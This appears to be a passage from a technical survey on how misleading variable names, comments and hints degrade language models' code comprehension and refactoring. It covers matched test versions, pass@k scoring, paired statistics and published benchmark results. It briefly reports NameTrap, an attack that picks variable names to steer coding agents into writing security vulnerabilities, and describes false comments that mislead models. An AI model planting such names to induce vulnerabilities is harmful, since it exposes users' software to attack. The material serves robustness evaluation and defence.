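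One way to avoid testing models on code they have memorized is to write new programs. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote the 164 problems of their HumanEval benchmark by hand, because models train on much of GitHub, which already contained solutions to many existing problems. HumanEval has been public since 2021, so it no longer offers this protection. Another way is to use private code. In *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025) took 30 of their 50 C files from internal automotive software, so nobody else can repeat the full test. Their translation system did 12% better on the public files. Memorization could explain the difference, but so could the internal files having more branches.

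Changing a familiar algorithm slightly also helps, for example by making a sort put even numbers first. A model that reproduces the standard version from memory will then fail even with the original names, so the tester can see the problem.

### Making the matched versions

Take the function from the earlier example, which returns the lowest price in a list, and suppose that its author named it correctly. The body stays the same in every version:

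| Version | Function name | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Original | `lowest_price` | Return the lowest price. |
| Neutral | `f1` | Return the final result. |
| Misleading | `highest_price` | Return the highest price. |

Combining three kinds of name with three kinds of comment gives nine versions. Changing the names or the comments but never both requires only five versions, but misses cases where a name and a comment mislead the model only in combination. A neutral comment is a better control than a deleted one, because deleting a comment also shortens the file.

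The neutral version is there because a misleading rename does two things at once. It removes a true cue and adds a false one. Write *O*, *N* and *M* for the success rates with original, neutral and misleading names. The total loss then splits into two parts:

*O* − *M* = (*O* − *N*) + (*N* − *M*).

The difference *O* − *N* measures what the model loses without the helpful cue, and *N* − *M* measures the added harm of the false one. In a code-completion test by Shen and colleagues, the older model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 succeeded on 86.2% of programs with original names, 89.4% with placeholders and 57.5% with names borrowed from unrelated code. The model did no worse with placeholders than with the original names, so the whole loss came from the false ones. Without the placeholder version, a reader could have attributed the loss to the missing original names.

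Plain placeholders such as `v1` and `v2` are a better choice for the neutral version than random strings, which evidently have their own effect on a model's output. *NameTrap* (2026) tested an attack that chooses variable names to steer coding agents toward particular security vulnerabilities. Averaged over six agents, the attack succeeded 31.1% of the time, compared with 11.8% for random names and 6.6% for neutral ones. With one agent, Claude Code, random names succeeded 60% of the time on one of the four types of vulnerability.

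Shen and colleagues built a framework, Face/Off, that automatically creates misleading versions of programs. It takes names from a randomly chosen donor program and assigns them by type and order of appearance. It then compares the syntax trees (the structured form that a parser builds from source text) of the original and renamed programs to confirm that only the names have changed. If the accompanying description mentions the function by name, Face/Off changes the name there too, so that the description doesn't reveal the original.

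Donor names also let the tester check whether a model's errors match what the false names imply. Shen and colleagues compared the models' descriptions of renamed code with descriptions of the donor program and found them more similar than chance would explain. When the task is to rewrite code, the tester can write down in advance which mistake each false name should cause. If `highest_price` misleads the model, for example, the wrong rewrites should return the maximum. Other errors suggest that the new names only confused it.

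### Controls for the misleading names

Besides having a different meaning, a misleading name may be longer, rarer or clumsier than the original, and any of these differences could affect the model's rewrite.

When Guzmán Lorenzo gave Claude Opus 4.6 an obfuscated physics simulation, the length of a name affected whether it appeared in the output. Under the heaviest obfuscation, which splits strings into pieces, the false name `amplification` appeared in none of six outputs, whereas the shorter `attraction` appeared in all six. This was probably because the obfuscator had split the longer name, not because of what the name meant. In later tests, Guzmán Lorenzo therefore matched the lengths, replacing `attraction` with `combustion` and `amplification` with `communication`. For `lowest_price`, a false name of equal length is `latest_price`, which suggests returning the last item in the list.

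True names elsewhere in the program can expose a false one, so the tester should compare versions in which one name is wrong with versions in which all of them are. When all the names are wrong, they can come from one coherent subject or from a random mixture. Guzmán Lorenzo first replaced whole sets of names with terms from a single subject, and the model kept some false names far more often than others. How well each name fitted the code seemed to explain the difference, until the model kept `combustion`, which does not fit a repelling force at all, in all five runs when the other names were an equally ill-fitting mixture. When every name came from engineering, the model corrected them all. The coherence of the whole set may therefore matter more than the fit of any one name, though other coherent subjects gave mixed results and each condition had only a few runs.

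A false name should also look like something a programmer would write. Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate-and-Purify*, had GPT-4 rate programs in which automatic attacks had changed the names, and from those ratings judged over 80% of the altered programs detectable. One attack had changed `swapBlank` to `swapBlace`. GPT-4 saw the original program next to the altered one, so the figure probably overstates how often a model would notice the change unaided. Still, a test with such names measures the effect of strange spelling as much as the effect of false meaning.

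Some researchers measure how far in meaning the new names are from the old ones. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) uses this distance to confirm that its misleading names differ from those produced by ordinary renaming. But accuracy was 33.1% on the fifth of cases with the largest distances, about the same as the baseline of 31.7%. Distance is a poor guide to how misleading a name is. For example, `banana` is far from `lowest_price` but doesn't suggest any particular program, while `highest_price` is close to it and suggests the opposite of what the program does.

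### Renames that change the program

Renaming leaves behavior alone only if nothing depends on how the name is spelled. Python's keyword arguments are a common exception, because the caller writes the parameter's name:

```python
def discounted(price, rate):
    return price * (1 - rate)

discounted(price=80, rate=0.25)
```

If a tool renames `rate` to `v2` inside the function but misses this call, the program stops with a `TypeError`. The call may be in another file, or in a customer's code that the tester has never seen.

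Serialized field names are more dangerous, because the program keeps running:

```python
import json

class Order:
    def __init__(self, total):
        self.total = total

print(json.dumps(vars(Order(30))))
```

This prints `{"total": 30}`. Renaming the field to `v1` everywhere makes it print `{"v1": 30}`, and any program that looks for `total` in the file will fail.

Three other cases follow the same pattern:

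- **Reflection:** Code that looks up a method from a string at run time, as in `getattr(shop, "lowest_price")`, will not find the method under its new name.
- **Database columns:** Many libraries derive a column's name from a field's name, so a renamed field leads to a query for a column that does not exist.
- **Exported symbols:** Other programs find a library's functions by name and cannot link to a renamed one.

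Comparing syntax trees will not reveal these problems, because the comparison is designed to ignore differences in names. Running the program will reveal them only if a test makes the keyword call or reads the JSON. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska reran every altered program against its assertions, which is a sensible minimum. The differential harness from the previous section is a stronger check, and the tester needs it anyway.

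Face/Off avoids the problem by not renaming identifiers that affect run-time lookup or contact with the outside world, so its result applies only to the remaining names. To study external functions too, Shen and colleagues added a line that gives the function a second name, such as `v7 = parse_date`, and used `v7` from there on. This preserves the behavior but adds code, so they also tested programs with a similar block of dead code and no renaming. The dead code alone cut GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy at matching code to descriptions from 78.3% to 64.0%, while three other models lost less than one point. Without this control, much of GPT-3.5-turbo's drop on renamed programs would have looked like an effect of the names.

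A rename can also break the test harness while leaving the program intact. Weiss and colleagues recorded setup errors in 1.3% of cases with unchanged programs and 2.0% of cases with one group of altered programs. In several other runs, the model provider's content filter rejected the altered request. Testers should record such cases separately, since counting them as wrong rewrites would make the alterations look more harmful than they are.

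The same team told the model to keep all identifiers unchanged so that the harness could find the functions. That instruction suits a test of behavior, but it forbids the model to correct a false name. A test of truthfulness should instead let the model change every name except the one the harness uses to call the program.

### Pass rates, worst cases and relative drops

The most common score for generated code is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes the oracle. Chen and colleagues estimate it by making *n* attempts per program, where *n* is at least *k*, and counting the number *c* that pass. Then

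pass@k = average over all programs of 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked from the *n* are all wrong. If 3 of 10 attempts pass, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is 92%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)ᵏ gives 83% for pass@5, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

The gap between 30% and 92% shows why *k* matters. Using a high *k* means assuming that an oracle will pick out the good attempt, which can hide most of the harm of a false name. For someone who asks for one rewrite and uses it, pass@1 is the relevant score.

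Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, extended pass@k to the worst case over a set of perturbations. They make *s* altered versions of each input and *n* attempts at each version. Attempt number *i* counts as robust only if it passes on all *s* versions. With *rc* as the number of robust attempts,

robust pass@k = average over all programs of 1 − C(*n* − *rc*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

The relative robustness drop is the share of the original success that disappears:

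relative drop = (pass@k − robust pass@k) / pass@k = 1 − robust pass@k / pass@k.

Wu, Li and colleagues use the same measure for code translation in *SoK: Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases*. For example, CodeGen-16B-mono, a model from 2022, solved 30.5% of HumanEval problems with the original function names and 21.3% in the worst case over several kinds of renaming, a relative drop of 30%. Those renames changed the style, spelling or wording of a name and were not meant to mislead.

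A perturbation can also turn a wrong answer into a right one, which the relative drop does not count. *ReCode* therefore has a third score, Robust Relative. It adds the number of problems that some perturbation breaks to the number that some perturbation fixes, and divides the sum by the total number of problems. For the same model and renames, it was 19.5%, roughly twice the 9-point fall in success.

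Worst-case scores from different studies are rarely comparable, because the studies use different numbers of versions and define the score differently. Each added version gives the model another chance to fail. *ReCode* recommends five versions of each perturbation to balance the strength of the test against the computation it needs. Its score for changes to documentation requires success on five versions of each of ten perturbations, or 50 in all. Weiss and colleagues instead take the lowest pass@k among the versions of a file. If a model passes each of two versions half the time, independently, their method gives 50%, whereas the formula above gives about 25% for *k* = 1.

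Every version must also get the same number of attempts. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska made up to two renamed variants of each program and reported the share of distinct programs that a model answered correctly. Most of the open models did better after renaming, one of them by 14 points. If success on either variant was enough, these gains may have arisen because a model had up to two chances at each renamed program and only one at the original.

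### A worked example with 200 programs

In a hypothetical example, a model rewrites 200 programs once in each version, and the oracle accepts 180 rewrites (90%) with original names, 168 (84%) with neutral names and 152 (76%) with misleading names. The acceptance rate falls 14 points from original to misleading names, 6 from losing the helpful names and 8 from the harm that false names add. The relative drop from the original rate is 1 − 84/90, or 6.7%, for neutral names and 1 − 76/90, or 15.6%, for misleading ones.

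The next step is to ask whether the 8 points could be luck. Each program appears in both versions, so the tester can compare them in pairs:

| | Correct with misleading names | Wrong with misleading names | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with neutral names | 146 | 22 | 168 |
| Wrong with neutral names | 6 | 26 | 32 |
| Total | 152 | 48 | 200 |

Only the 28 programs with different outcomes carry information about the difference. If misleading names were no worse than neutral ones, each of these programs would be equally likely to fall on either side, and the chance of a split of 22 to 6 or more uneven, in either direction, would be about 0.004. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. The result is good evidence that the misleading names did harm, but the size of the harm is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 13 points.

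Pairing makes the test more sensitive. If the tester had used 200 programs for the neutral names and a different 200 for the misleading ones, the same percentages would give a p-value of about 0.045.

A report should give the number of programs that changed in each direction, because the percentages alone do not determine the result of a paired test. For example, the 6-point loss from original to neutral names is a net difference of 12 programs. The p-value would be about 0.0005 if 12 programs got worse and none got better, but about 0.11 if 30 got worse and 18 got better.

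Testing many models or sets of names will also produce some small p-values by chance. Shen and colleagues correct for this in one of their experiments with Holm's method, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

### Ordinary variation between runs

Language models usually pick each next word partly at random, so the same request can produce different rewrites. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero does not fully remove this variation. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 produced between 6 and 11 different programs per experiment at temperature zero, although all of them were correct. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 has no temperature setting. The model's overall success rate stayed close to 96% over three identical runs, even though the number of valid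 test cases changed for 10 of the 43 requirements.

In the 200-program example, suppose the model has a 90% chance of success on every program. Two runs on identical files, with no renaming, will disagree on about 36 programs, about 18 that succeed only in the first run and 18 that succeed only in the second. A model that always succeeds on 180 programs and always fails on the other 20 also scores 90%, but its runs will never disagree. Only repeated runs on the unchanged programs can distinguish the two models.

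The paired test allows for this kind of chance variation, so the p-value of 0.004 is still valid. But the tester cannot conclude that false names misled the model on 22 particular programs, because some of those would also have failed with neutral names on a second try. To identify the vulnerable programs, the tester has to run the model on each version several times.

Worst-case scores are more sensitive to chance. If the model succeeds 90% of the time on every program, the chance of five successes in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Testing five copies of the unchanged program would therefore give a "robust" pass rate of 59%, a relative drop of 34%. *ReCode* avoided this randomness by using greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word. Where greedy decoding is impossible, the tester should compare the worst-case score with one computed the same way from repeated runs of the original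 program. Weiss and colleagues ran their unchanged C files 20 times to get such a baseline.

Repeated runs also make small effects easier to detect. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score into two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

Data variance comes from the choice of programs, and prediction variance comes from a model giving different answers to the same program. Averaging several runs reduces only the prediction variance, but this was usually the larger part in Wang's comparisons between models. On HumanEval, a model that scores around 50% must differ from another by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if the tester ignores that both models answered the same problems. Pairing their results by problem reduces this to about 8 points, and averaging several runs as well reduces it to between 2 and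 4. The same reasoning applies when one model is given two versions of a program.

A tester who runs each of 200 programs five times should average the runs for each program first and then compare the 200 averages, because repeated runs don't add programs to the sample. A company that wants to translate exactly these 200 files needs to know only how much the results vary from run to run. Anyone who wants to predict results on other code also has to account for the data variance, which comes from the choice of programs.

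## How misleading names and comments affect a model's reading of code

The simplest use of matched versions is to ask a model what each version of a program returns. The model rewrites nothing, and the tester finds the right answer by running the program once. Researchers call the task output prediction. A question looks like this:

```python
def count_late(days):
    total = 0
    for d in days:
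        if d > 30:
            total += 1
    return total

assert count_late([12, 45, 31, 30]) == ???
```

The answer is 2, because only 45 and 31 are greater than 30. If a model answers 2 for this version but 3 whenever a comment says that a bill is late on day 30, the comment has changed how the model reads the condition.

A model that misreads the condition may write `>=` when it refactors the function. But a wrong prediction of what the function returns doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong translation, because a model can translate `d > 30` into Rust symbol by symbol without working out the result. A correct prediction doesn't guarantee a correct translation either, because it covers only one input.

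A model can also reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska had experts read the explanations models gave for their correct predictions on LiveCodeBench. The reasoning was flawed for 55.1% of the correct answers from Llama 3.2, a small model from 2024, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, from late 2025.

### False comments, print statements and hints

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of misleading text, with 1,279 questions from two sources. CRUXEval supplies 800 short Python functions that a language model wrote, all with the uninformative name `f`. LiveCodeBench supplies 479 questions about 85 solutions that people submitted to the programming site LeetCode, and these have descriptive function names. The 17 models in the main test date from 2024 and early 2025.

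Lam and colleagues first removed the comments from every program and standardized its layout. They then made seven altered versions and ran each one to confirm that it still gave the right result. The table shows their changes applied to `count_late` and the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the models answered without writing out any steps.

| Change | Applied to `count_late` | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench | All questions |
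|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral renaming | `def f(Var_1):` | 2.4 | 8.2 | 4.6 |
| Convoluted conditions | `if not (d <= 30):` | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Useless code | `if False: total = 99` | 8.0 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| The three changes above together | | 13.2 | 15.5 | 14.0 |
| Misleading comments | `# Stops at the first late bill` | 12.0 | 16.0 | 13.5 |
| Misleading print statements | `print("Stops at the first late bill")` | 12.3 | 15.0 | 13.3 |
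| False hint about the result | `return total  # returns 3` | 7.1 | 17.8 | 11.1 |

Neutral renaming hurt performance only slightly on CRUXEval, where the function's name already carried no information. The drop on LiveCodeBench was more than three times as large.

Misleading comments lowered scores by about 13 points, nearly three times as much as neutral renaming did. The models had no accurate comments to begin with, so the whole drop comes from the added text. Some of it may come from distraction rather than from the text being false, since useless code also adds irrelevant material but makes no claims about the program, and it lowered scores by 6.5 points. Lam and colleagues did not test true or uninformative comments of the same length, which would have separated the two effects.

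The print statements carried the same kind of message as the comments and did about the same damage. They change what the program displays, so these programs are not strictly equivalent in behavior to the originals, but the test compared only returned values.

GPT-4o wrote both the misleading comments and the hints, and the researchers filtered its output by hand. The comments are generic and openly contradict the code. The hints are plausible, specific claims that point to a wrong result. Models differed in which of the two lowered their scores more. On LiveCodeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 7 points with misleading comments and 32 with false hints, while Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 34 with the comments and 13 with the hints. Testing a model with only one kind of false text may therefore overstate its robustness.

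Within most model families, the larger models lost less accuracy. With misleading comments, the version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) lost about half of its original accuracy, and the version with 72 billion lost about 15%.

The harm also depends on the task. Lam and colleagues gave the models an output and asked for any input that produces it. Misleading comments raised accuracy slightly, by 4% of the original score on average. Many inputs may be correct in this task, and a false comment can steer a model toward an easy one. If a comment says that a loop never runs, the model may try an empty list, which is simple to check and may well work. False hints still lowered accuracy by 20% of the original score.

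### Reasoning helps, at a price

In a second round, Lam and colleagues told the same 17 models to work through each program step by step before answering. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on unaltered programs from 69% to 92%. It also made most models harder to mislead, with the average relative drop in accuracy falling from 24% to 15% for misleading comments and from 20% to 6% for false hints.

Step-by-step reasoning helped less with misleading print statements, reducing the loss of accuracy only from 24% to 20%. A model that simulates a program line by line also simulates its print statements, and Lam and colleagues found that models often built the printed messages into their reasoning. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 42% of its accuracy to print statements when it reasoned in steps and 32% when it didn't.

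The version of *CodeCrash* published at NeurIPS 2025 reports an overall relative drop of 23.2% for immediate answers and 13.8% with step-by-step reasoning. Both figures include the effects of changes other than misleading text. In an earlier version with nearly the same averages, the combined structural changes receive half of the weight.

Lam and colleagues also tested three reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps without being asked. The table gives their results on LiveCodeBench. The last column shows how many tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) each model used for reasoning per question.

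| Model | Accuracy, unaltered | Misleading comments | Misleading prints | False hints | Tokens, unaltered → false hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0% | −12.3 | −3.5 | −19.6 | 240 → 330 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | −5.6 | −0.6 | −28.4 | 1,084 → 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | −2.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 906 → 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0% | −4.6 | −1.9 | −1.0 | 1,518 → 3,713 |

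DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B almost always rejected the false hints but used two to three times as many tokens to do so. All three models dismissed print statements more readily than comments, which suggests that they treated comments as somewhat authoritative.

The result for o3-mini is unusual. At high effort, it answered every unaltered question correctly but got 136 of 479 wrong when a comment hinted at a false result. More reasoning increased the loss, from 20 points at low effort to 28 at high effort. Some of its answers hit the 20,000-token limit, but this can't explain the whole loss. If all 136 wrong answers had hit the limit, the average over all 479 questions would have been at least 5,600 tokens, well above the actual 3,767. Each reasoning model answered each question only once, so differences of a point or two in the table mean little, but a loss of 28 points is far too large to be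 noise.

QwQ-32B sometimes failed more dramatically. In one case that Lam and colleagues traced, it correctly worked out that a program returns −1, then reached a comment that gave the answer as 12. It went through the program again, got −1 again, looked for an interpretation that would make 12 correct, and finally wrote "Hmm" more than 12,000 times. It produced over 32,000 tokens in 4 of the 479 questions with false hints. That is rare, but anyone running a model over a large codebase should limit its output and count the requests that reach the limit.

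### Missing names and false names

*CodeCrash* tests false comments but no false names. In results published in October 2025, Le and colleagues tested both missing and misleading names on GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. They also compared two kinds of reading, predicting a program's output and summarizing its purpose. GPT-4o scored each summary against a reference.

Removing informative names made the summaries much worse. One class in ClassEval, a benchmark of Python classes with descriptive names, implements the game Minesweeper. GPT-4o identified the game and described how a player wins when it saw the original names, but without them it listed updates to a grid and never mentioned a game. GPT-4o's average score for summaries of whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. The other three models lost between 11 and 20 points.

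On LiveCodeBench, no model's summary score fell by more than 6 points. The typical variable name there is two characters long, compared with eight in ClassEval, so renaming removes little information. Contest programs also tend to use standard algorithms, which a model can recognize from their structure.

Part of the drop in scores on ClassEval occurs because renaming removes information that the rest of the code doesn't contain. If only the names showed that a grid of numbers was a minefield, no reader could recover that fact from the renamed code, and a summary that describes the grid correctly will still score badly against a reference that mentions Minesweeper. The same limit applies to decompiled code.

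Output prediction suffered much less. Le and colleagues kept only the more complex programs for this test, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and ran each five times. Averaged over the four models, the accuracy was:

| Names | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Neutral (`var1`, `method1`) | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| Strings of look-alike characters | 75.8% | 76.3% |
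| Terms from another field, such as medicine | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| Misleading | 81.1% | 87.2% |

Models did no worse with misleading names than with neutral ones on ClassEval, and somewhat better on LiveCodeBench. They did worst with names made of look-alike characters, although such names suggest nothing false. Perhaps the models confused one variable with another, as a person would. One set has only 37 programs, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence in either direction.

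In Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's mutation study, which first appeared in May 2025 and now covers nine models, renaming raised the accuracy of eight of them on LiveCodeBench. This appears to conflict with the findings above, but the renaming is much lighter than in the other studies. Each altered program contains a single change, such as the variable `arr` becoming `eAJMfVcq`, and the other names usually stay. A renamed program may also have had two chances to succeed against one for the original, as explained in the account of scoring methods. Most models could try again after feedback that an answer was wrong, and GPT-5.2 needed more than one attempt for 8.6% of its correct answers. The gains are therefore poor evidence that renaming helps, though they do suggest that losing one name among many does little damage.

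In the same study, accuracy fell sharply when the researchers moved the last one or two passes of a loop from inside the loop to after it. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.2 fell from 97.1% to 29.0% and Gemini 3 from 100% to 29.6%. All nine models, weak and strong, kept between 24% and 33% of their original score, as one would expect if only about 30% of the programs had a loop suitable for the change and the rest counted as failures. The paper reports its scores as shares of the benchmark's programs, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Until someone recomputes the scores on the altered programs alone, the drop should not count as proof that strong models can't follow an unrolled loop.

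Distinguishing the loss of a true cue from the addition of a false one helps reconcile these results. A model that can trace the code loses little when a name is missing, if the question is about behavior. A false name can suggest a wrong answer, and the harm depends on whether the model relies on the name instead of tracing the code. In Shen and colleagues' completion test, false names did far more damage than placeholders. Le and colleagues required their models to simulate the program step by step, which may be why false names had so little effect in their study.

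GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 are the newest models in any of these studies, but Orvalho and Kwiatkowska did not test them with misleading names or comments. The newest models tested with false comments are the reasoning models of early 2025. None of the studies covers a leading model released in 2026. Testing one would require longer programs than these studies used, because o3-mini already answered every unaltered LiveCodeBench question correctly.

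### The same programs in front of students

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, from June 2026, compares models with people on identical questions. In an earlier study, 50 computer science undergraduates predicted the output of 20 functions, ten in Python and ten in JavaScript, each under 15 lines long. Every function came in five versions, from the original to a heavily obfuscated one. The new study tested seven models with at most 8 billion parameters on the same versions, repeating each question 25 times with varying instructions, some allowing long reasoning and others setting tight limits.

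Two of the versions scramble the control flow. The obfuscator cuts the function into blocks and adds a dispatcher, code that selects which block runs next, so the order of the text no longer shows the order of execution. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Version | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B | All students | Most experienced students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.8% | 45.0% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
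| Neutral names | 64.2% | 44.0% | 38.7% | 44.0% |
| Misleading names | 51.8% | 34.2% | 38.0% | 55.6% |
| Scrambled control flow | 57.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 40.0% |
| Neutral names and scrambled control flow | 56.2% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 37.5% |

Both models were as accurate with neutral names as with the originals, but misleading names lowered their accuracy by about 10 points or more. For the DeepSeek model, misleading names lowered accuracy more than scrambled control flow did. The other five models scored no higher than 24% on any version, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

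Overall, the students did about equally well with neutral and misleading names. Those who reported the most programming experience did best on the misleading versions, perhaps because they noticed that the names made no sense and turned to the code. But they were only a fraction of the 50 students, so a few lucky answers could have changed their percentage a lot. All the students were undergraduates, so the results are weak evidence about professional programmers.

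The model results still rest on only 20 functions. Most of the DeepSeek model's drop came from the ten JavaScript functions, where its score fell from 58% with neutral names to 38% with misleading ones. In Python it fell only from 70% to 65%. The comparison shows that false names can mislead a small reasoning model that does well without meaningful names, but not how large the effect is in general.

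The researchers also looked for warning signs, using nine models and 50 other programs. One possible sign was the model's confidence, measured by the probability it gave its own words. Among tasks that the models kept getting wrong, misleading names lowered confidence in the wrong answers on 26 and raised it on 24. Reasoning length was no more useful, since wrong answers took an average of 1,011 tokens with neutral names and 1,014 with misleading ones. False hints in *CodeCrash*, by contrast, more than doubled the length of most models' reasoning. A model can notice when the result stated in a comment contradicts its own calculation, but a wrong variable name may never produce such a contradiction, which would make it harder to catch.

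### Why models rely on names and comments

Memory is the best-supported explanation for part of the effect. Le and colleagues changed the inputs in the benchmark questions so that the correct outputs changed too, and counted how often a model still gave the old output. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did so 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike names and twice with misleading names. Llama 4 Maverick's counts were 9, 5 and 3. A familiar name apparently helps a model recall an answer it saw in training. But DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output on LiveCodeBench, so the explanation doesn't fit every model. Memory also explains the harm from missing names better than the harm from false comments.

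The evidence suggests that models use false comments as a shortcut, accepting the stated conclusion instead of tracing a loop through its many steps. False hints lowered scores by 18 points on LiveCodeBench and 7 on the simpler CRUXEval, which is consistent with models relying on hints more when code is harder to trace. Telling a model to work step by step reduced the harm. Lam and colleagues also describe two ways written reasoning goes wrong. A model may get distracted by a false message and stop following the code, or it may rationalize the message by inventing an account of the code that makes it true.

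Lam and colleagues told three models to ignore comments and anything else that is not code. The instruction made almost no difference when the models answered without reasoning step by step. GPT-4o's accuracy on LiveCodeBench with misleading comments went from 45.7% to 45.9%, compared with 64.5% without the comments. With step-by-step reasoning, the instruction raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 70.2% to 82.1%, still 10 points below its accuracy on clean code. Models evidently can't disregard comments altogether even when told to, and they seem to need intermediate steps to work around the false text.

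Researchers can only conjecture why false names and comments affect models so strongly. The usual explanation is that models learn to trust names and comments because doing so helps on most training data, and they continue to do so when the names and comments are false. A finding from outside programming is consistent with this. In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues studied a setting in which written rules can overturn common knowledge, for example by making lava safe. Models had trouble suppressing what they had learned about lava, and larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones. A false function name creates a similar conflict between a word's usual meaning and what the code does. The analogy is imperfect, since larger models generally resisted false comments better in *CodeCrash*.

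Training experiments have not yet tested the account directly. Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters on altered code. Damaging the code's structure hurt the models' performance more than replacing names with placeholders or attaching the wrong comments. Models can therefore learn a good deal from code whose comments are false. Finding out whether such training also makes a model rely less on comments would require a test like *CodeCrash* before and after the training.

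## Refactoring, from a single function to a whole repository

Liang and colleagues point out that edits count as refactoring only if they preserve behavior and serve a structural goal. A model can preserve behavior by returning the code unchanged, but any edit it makes to improve the structure could break something.

The size of that risk depends partly on the request. A developer may ask for shorter code or faster code, hand over one function or a whole program, and allow or forbid the model to leave the code alone. Suppose that the request concerns this Python function, which removes duplicates from a list:

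```python
def unique(items):
    result = []
    for item in items:
        if item not in result:
            result.append(item)
    return result
```

A model asked to simplify the function might write `return list(set(items))`. It might write the same line if asked to speed the function up, because Python finds an item in a set much faster than in a long list. But a set does not keep its items in order, so the rewrite may return `[1, 3]` for `[3, 1, 3]`, where the original returns `[3, 1]`. A test on `[1, 1, 2]` would probably miss the change.

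The alternative `list(dict.fromkeys(items))` keeps the order, but it raises a `TypeError` if the items are lists, which the original handles. Telling the model that it may return the code unchanged matters most in a case like this, where it can't see whether any caller depends on the order. A misleading function name such as `to_set` would make the model more likely to discard the order, because the order would look irrelevant.

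### How often small refactorings change behavior

In February 2026, Dristi and Dwyer published the most direct measurement of this risk. They gave six models 364 Python programs from three benchmarks: all 164 functions in HumanEval, 100 short functions from MBPP, and 100 complete programs from APPS. They asked each model to simplify every program and, in a separate request, to make it faster, which gave 4,368 refactorings. In both requests, they told the model to return the original if it could not change it safely. They then used differential fuzzing to compare the old and new code on 2,000 inputs per function or 1,000 per complete program.

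The researchers excluded refactorings that did not compile or timed out, then analyzed the remaining 3,538. Of these, 933 (26%) gave a different result from the original on at least one input. Each pair of figures in the table lists simplification first, then optimization.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | APPS | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral 22B | 24% / 27% | 36% / 51% | 40% / 42% | 35.1% |
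| StarChat2 15B | 26% / 32% | 33% / 32% | 46% / 35% | 34.2% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 33% / 31% | 24% / 23% | 27% / 16% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 13% / 18% | 27% / 18% | 30% / 28% | 22.0% |
| Olmo-3 32B | 19% / 14% | 13% / 9% | 44% / 28% | 21.7% |
| GPT-4o | 9% / 20% | 16% / 27% | 20% / 29% | 18.6% |

Asking models to simplify code and asking them to optimize it each changed the code's behavior in about 26% of cases, although Dristi and Dwyer had expected simplification to be easier. On all three datasets, GPT-4o was safer when simplifying and Olmo-3 was safer when optimizing. Testers therefore have to measure which request is riskier for the model they use.

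On average, the models broke complete programs more often than single functions, with a rate of 32% on APPS compared with 25% on MBPP and 22% on HumanEval. CodeLlama was an exception, since it broke a smaller share of the complete programs than of the HumanEval functions. It may have left more of the complete programs unchanged, which the study counts as equivalent. The study doesn't report how many answers were unchanged, so a low rate could mean either that a model refactors well or that it often returns the code as it was.

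Of the 933 faulty refactorings, 202, or just over a fifth, passed the datasets' own tests. Having more tests of the same kind did not help much. APPS averages 21 tests per problem and MBPP has three, yet both sets of tests missed about 22% of the faulty refactorings. A reviewer who sees only that the tests pass would find it more useful to know what share of passing refactorings are wrong. If every equivalent refactoring also passed, about 2,800 passed and 7% of those were wrong.

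These figures come from older models, including CodeLlama from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024. For CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Olmo-3, the paper links to base models, which have not been specifically trained to follow instructions. Each model had one attempt at each request and could not run its code, whereas today's agents usually can. A loop that sent failing code back for repair might have fixed many of the 731 refactorings that the tests caught, but it would have accepted the other 202 as finished.

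Dristi and Dwyer dropped 830 refactorings, nearly a fifth of the total. Including them would raise the overall failure rate from 26% to 40% if all were faulty, or lower it to 21% if all were correct. The researchers planted no false names or comments, so the study measures the risk of refactoring itself. Misleading context might add to that risk.

### Newer models, checked without running the code

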